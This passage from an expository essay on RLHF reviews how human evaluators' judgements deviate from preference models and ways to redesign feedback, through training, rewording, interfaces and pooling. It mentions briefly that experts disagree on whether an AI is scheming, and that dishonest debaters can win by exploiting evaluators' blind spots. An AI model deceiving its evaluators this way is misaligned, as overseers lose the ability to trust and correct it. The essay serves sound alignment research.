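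Another reply is that a reward function need not be anything in a person's head. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a view among some behavioural economists that preferences are mainly a tool for summarising people's habits, duties and sense of what others expect. A reward function could be useful as a summary, just as a national inflation rate is useful without being the price of any one product. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this, since they think training on a weak preference can be defensible, for example when someone picks A in 75% of contexts.

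This reply works well for predicting or imitating people, but it gives less support for correcting their choices. If a reward function only summarizes someone's choices, there is no separate fact about what she wants that could make some of those choices mistakes. Anyone who corrects them needs another standard, such as whether an answer is accurate or what she would say after thinking it over.

### Norms instead of preferences

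Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow the standards of the role they fill, instead of anybody's preferences. They argue that developers' current practice is already closer to this than to following preferences. An evaluator who compares two answers is usually judging how well they meet a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than which she would enjoy more, much as a dog show judge applies the breed standard whichever dog she would prefer to take home. They call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this reading and adds that a system trained on such judgements follows a snapshot that doesn't update as people and the world change.

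They still accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another and a single score can represent the result. A general-purpose assistant also meets people whose values conflict or change. The standard they suggest for it is that of a good assistant, who doesn't assume certainty about what people want and helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. Such an assistant still has to learn what each user wants, so reward inference remains part of the job.

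An evaluator's role can also provide the normative assumption needed to count the extra credit she gives confident answers as an error. If her task is to judge accuracy, she should not reward an answer just because she enjoys reading it.

The proposal still requires a model of judgement. The people in PluriHarms were judging harmfulness, a standard rather than a personal taste, and their ratings still depended on wording. People also disagree about what the standards should be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them, a political process that could take a long time.

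### What a retest could decide

Asking evaluators the same question twice in the same words can't refute the idea that they construct their preferences from the cues in front of them, because the same cues may lead them to the same answer. A better experiment would repeat the original wording for some evaluators and give others an equivalent new wording the second time. It could also include Wu's swaps and test whether people later prefer the reply they wrongly believe they chose. Wu lists retesting as future work.

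| View | Same wording again | Equivalent new wording | After a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward with random error | Changes mainly on close pairs | No more changes than with the same wording | No effect |
| Fixed reward with systematic bias | Changes mainly on close pairs | A shift that a model of the bias can predict | No effect, unless the swap triggers a bias |
| Constructed preference | Often the same answer | A shift, with no wording that gives the true answer | A shift towards the swapped reply |
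| Role-specific norm | More agreement when the question names the standard | Little shift if both wordings name the same standard | Little effect when the standard is clear |

Non-attitudes would produce near-chance agreement, even when the wording is the same and even on pairs where one reply looks clearly better to the researchers.

The second and third views can both explain why answers shift when the wording changes. To separate them, researchers could show evaluators both wordings side by side, point out that their answers conflict, and ask which answer they stand by. If evaluators had a stable want that one wording distorted, most should settle on the same answer whichever wording they saw first. But if 70% settle on answer A after seeing one wording first, and only 40% do after seeing the other first, then even their considered answers depend on the order of the questions. A developer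 who claimed to have recovered what they wanted would then have to explain which group's answers were right.

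## Is it easier to change how people give feedback than to model it?

If the wording of a question changes people's answers, developers can keep a simple model of judgement and adjust the wording, instructions, training or interface until people's feedback fits the model better. This prescriptive approach is attractive because nobody has to describe every quirk of human judgement first.

### Three ways to make people fit the model

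In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used the delivery-van game again. Earlier subjects had judged clips of the van partly by the rewards within them (partial return) and partly by how good the decisions were (regret). The researchers tried to push new subjects towards one of these criteria. They again taught every subject the reward function and hid it from the learning algorithm.

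In one experiment, researchers showed subjects each clip's partial return or regret beside the clip, without telling them to use the number. Developers couldn't do this in practice, because calculating the number requires the reward function they are trying to learn. The experiment tests how much people can be influenced.

In another experiment, the researchers taught subjects to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them feedback on practice pairs. They also asked subjects which path had the higher "score so far" or "biggest possible final score", instead of the usual "Which path do you prefer?" In a follow-up, subjects received the same training and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards.

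The simplest intervention changed only the question, to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. In this follow-up, the researchers also tested a model based on the *change in expected return*, which scores a clip by how much the van's expected total rose or fell, including changes due to luck. For this model, they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

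In the table, agreement is the share of choices that match the target model with its noise removed. The last column compares the learned rewards with those from the control group.

| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Agreement without it | Agreement with it | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
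| Show the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Train | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Train | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Train, then switch games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Train, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
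| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Reword, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Reword, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Showing people the quantity worked, and so did training them, except that training in regret didn't carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, since subjects who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to focus than those who had learned partial return, and rated their own ability to do the calculation lower. Also, untrained subjects already agreed with regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

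Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only the shift towards partial return was significant. In the game with tunnels, neither question significantly moved people towards its target model. Asking which path people would prefer to start with made their choices fit the regret model significantly better, although this was not the intended effect.

These groups are small. The statistical tests also probably overstate how certain the results are, because they treat every comparison as a separate observation even though each person supplied about 50. The researchers removed 19 of 49 subjects from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first rewording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, so the results describe people who understood the task.

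Better agreement did not always produce better rewards. Training people towards partial return raised agreement by 22 points, yet the learned rewards led to good driving less often than the control group's. The likely reason is that a partial-return learner does badly without enough pairs in which one trip ended early, as in the earlier van study. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, labelled by the partial-return model, the results improved for every group. In the spaceship game, training people in regret left agreement unchanged but improved the learned rewards, though with ten people per group, that could be chance.

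### Truer, or only easier to fit?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their reward function, not the reward function itself. Their experiments can't show whether they succeeded, because the experimenters assigned the rewards that the subjects pursued. The experiments do show that the feedback usually became a better guide to those rewards.

After the training, the researchers asked subjects how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. So people trained in partial return gave answers that fitted the model well, but they only partly believed in those answers.

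Such answers can still be useful if the learner treats them as measurements. Someone can report which path has the higher score so far without preferring that path. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting judgements of both immediate outcomes and decisions, because together they reveal more than either does alone. For example, judgements of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judgements of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

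The choices of the evaluator who rewards confident answers already fit the noisy-rational model if her bonus for confidence is counted as reward. Training her to follow the model more closely would therefore make her choices more regular but leave the bonus in place. To remove it, developers have to tell her what to ignore, for instance by asking her to judge accuracy alone. That is also a normative assumption, but it is stated in the instructions, so anyone who can see them can object to it.

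### Feedback as a survey

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that developers already shape feedback heavily, by telling raters in advance what good behaviour is and by filtering out or merging their disagreements. They compare the process to survey research, because it collects and combines human judgements, and to content moderation, because it determines what a system may produce. Outsiders often can't see the instructions given to raters.

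D'Alonzo and colleagues find current practice weak in several respects by the standards of survey research. One is *construct validity*, which is whether a question measures what it is meant to measure. Raters asked which answer is more helpful may choose the longer one instead. Another is the definition of the population. A polling company has to say whose opinions its sample represents, but a developer who hires a few hundred contractors may never say whether they represent its users, the public or only themselves. D'Alonzo and colleagues also fault how developers combine and interpret the answers.

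Their evidence includes a critical reading of OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents since 2017. This reading can show what the company has disclosed, which they consider insufficient, but not everything it does. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) had already made the general complaint in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, where they pointed out that few machine-learning researchers have any training in how to collect data.

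Survey designers also have to account for people who answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. Deciding whether to tell raters what their answers are for therefore means deciding what to measure. An answer given to teach a system fairness may show how the rater thinks the system should behave rather than what she would choose for herself.

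### Helping people read long answers

Another kind of redesign changes what evaluators see. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes DxHF, an interface for comparing two long answers. A language model extracts a list of factual claims from each answer. The interface fades the less relevant claims, draws links between claims about the same point, and labels the links with keywords. Evaluators can switch back to the full text at any time, and they still finish by choosing one answer.

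Showing evaluators a list of claims could reduce the extra credit they give to confident writing, since the list removes much of the tone. Developers probably want that for a factual report, but in a letter of condolence it would remove most of what matters. The evaluator also depends on the model that extracts the claims. If the model leaves out an error, the evaluator is less likely to notice it than if they had read the original text.

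Shi's other main example is an interface for judging simulated robots. It groups similar behaviours on a circular chart, and evaluators compare whole groups instead of single pairs, so each judgement yields many comparisons. OpenAI used a simpler version of this idea for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by having people rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but they all come from one person's reading of one question, so a model trained on them as if they were 36 independent opinions would be overconfident. OpenAI's researchers therefore handled the pairs from each question together. Shi describes these designs but doesn't measure how much they improve the feedback.

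### The procedure as the thing to design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes human error in feedback in its research programme. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda treats this error as a problem of *mechanism design*, which means designing rules that produce good collective results from imperfect individuals. The agenda assumes that someone could in theory establish how good an AI's output is, and that the AI knows more about the task than the people judging it. AISI then asks which procedures would help.

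One way to change how people give feedback is to pool several people's judgements, which reduces errors that differ between people but strengthens errors they share. Suppose 11 evaluators judge independently. If each picks the better answer 70% of the time, the majority will be right 92% of the time. But if the worse answer sounds confident and each evaluator picks the better one only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 25% of the time.

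Weighting judgements by confidence has a similar weakness. If two evaluators are 60% sure of answer A and a third is 95% sure of answer B, adding up their log-odds gives 0.8 for A and 2.9 for B, so B wins. This is the right result if the third evaluator is confident because she recognised a mistake in A, but the wrong one if she is confident because B's tone impressed her. AISI also asks whether evaluators would do better if they could discuss an answer first, question the AI that wrote it, or get help from a weaker AI. Evaluators might ignore the weaker AI or follow it uncritically.

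Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from AISI, name five bottlenecks:

- People's judgements are biased and change with the context.
- People hold different values and disagree about them.
- They can pay attention to only so much and get through only so many outputs.
- They have trouble working out what would have happened otherwise, which is called counterfactual reasoning.
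- They can't reliably check work that goes beyond their expertise.

Most of the models of judgement in earlier sections address only the bias. The van experiments also involved counterfactual reasoning, because judging by regret means working out what the van could have done instead, and this was the calculation that tired people. Rewording can't settle a real disagreement about values or let an evaluator check a proof she can't follow.

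### Where each approach is cheaper

Training evaluators is affordable if they stay long enough to make many judgements. In the van experiments, subjects who learned a model took about twice as long as those who didn't, which raised the payment from $3.75 to $7.50 at $15 an hour. Paying for those fifteen extra minutes adds a lot to the cost per judgement if someone judges only 50 pairs, but very little if a contractor judges thousands. Rewording the question costs almost nothing. Using 11 people per answer multiplies the cost of every judgement, whereas a statistical correction requires a human study first, but after that its cost doesn't grow with the number of comparisons.

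If a model of judgement fits the people who gave the feedback, developers can use it to reinterpret feedback they have already collected, which redesigning the procedure can't change. Developers can also combine the two approaches. Suppose 73% of evaluators chose the confident answer under the old procedure, and 60% choose it under a new one that hides the tone. The difference in log-odds is about 0.6, and a developer could subtract that amount from the log-odds of choosing the confident answer in other old comparisons between a confident answer and a cautious one. This assumes that tone had the same effect in all of them and that hiding it changed nothing else.

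People keep some habits even after instruction. In the first rewording experiment, subjects still considered where a path ended when asked about immediate outcomes. In the van game, about a quarter of choices departed from the target model even after training and with a question that named the quantity. The learner still needs to account for these remaining errors, and noisy rationality is adequate only if the errors aren't biased in one direction.

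Neither approach does well on tasks beyond the evaluator's expertise. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human as fast becoming the weak link as AI outputs grow longer and more complex. A model of judgement can't supply knowledge that the evaluator lacks. Changing how people give feedback might help, by splitting a hard question into easier ones. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that some of the parts will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI is scheming. Splitting helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and nobody yet knows how often that is true of alignment research. Another option is to have two AIs argue in front of a human judge, but AISI notes that in earlier OpenAI studies with human debaters, dishonest debaters could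 win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose errors were hard to find.

### Knowing what to change

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew which two models to compare because earlier work had measured how people judge the van. Without a description of how people judge, developers have to guess which part of the feedback procedure is at fault. For instance, a fact-checking tool will help evaluators who miss the errors in confident answers, but evaluators who see the errors and still reward the confident tone may need clearer instructions.

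The effect of giving people more time to think can depend heavily on why they err. In the drift-diffusion model, people gather evidence until it reaches a boundary, which is higher for more careful evaluators. Raising the boundary from 1 to 2 has the following effects.

| Reward gap | Choose the better answer, boundary 1 | Choose the better answer, boundary 2 | Extra time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
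| 0.05 | 52% | 55% | 2.99 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 88% | 2.12 |
| 3 | 99.8% | Almost 100% | 0.33 |

The extra time is best spent on pairs of medium difficulty, which fits AISI's remark that people should ideally decide very easy and very hard cases quickly. But the table assumes that the evidence points towards the better answer. If the accurate answer is better by 0.3 and the other answer's confident tone adds 0.8, the evidence drifts towards the wrong answer at a rate of 0.5, and the same extra care raises the share of wrong choices from 73% to 88%. If the tone only creates a first impression that checking would correct, more time would help. A developer who doesn't know which case applies to the evaluators can't tell whether a longer deadline will make the feedback better or worse.
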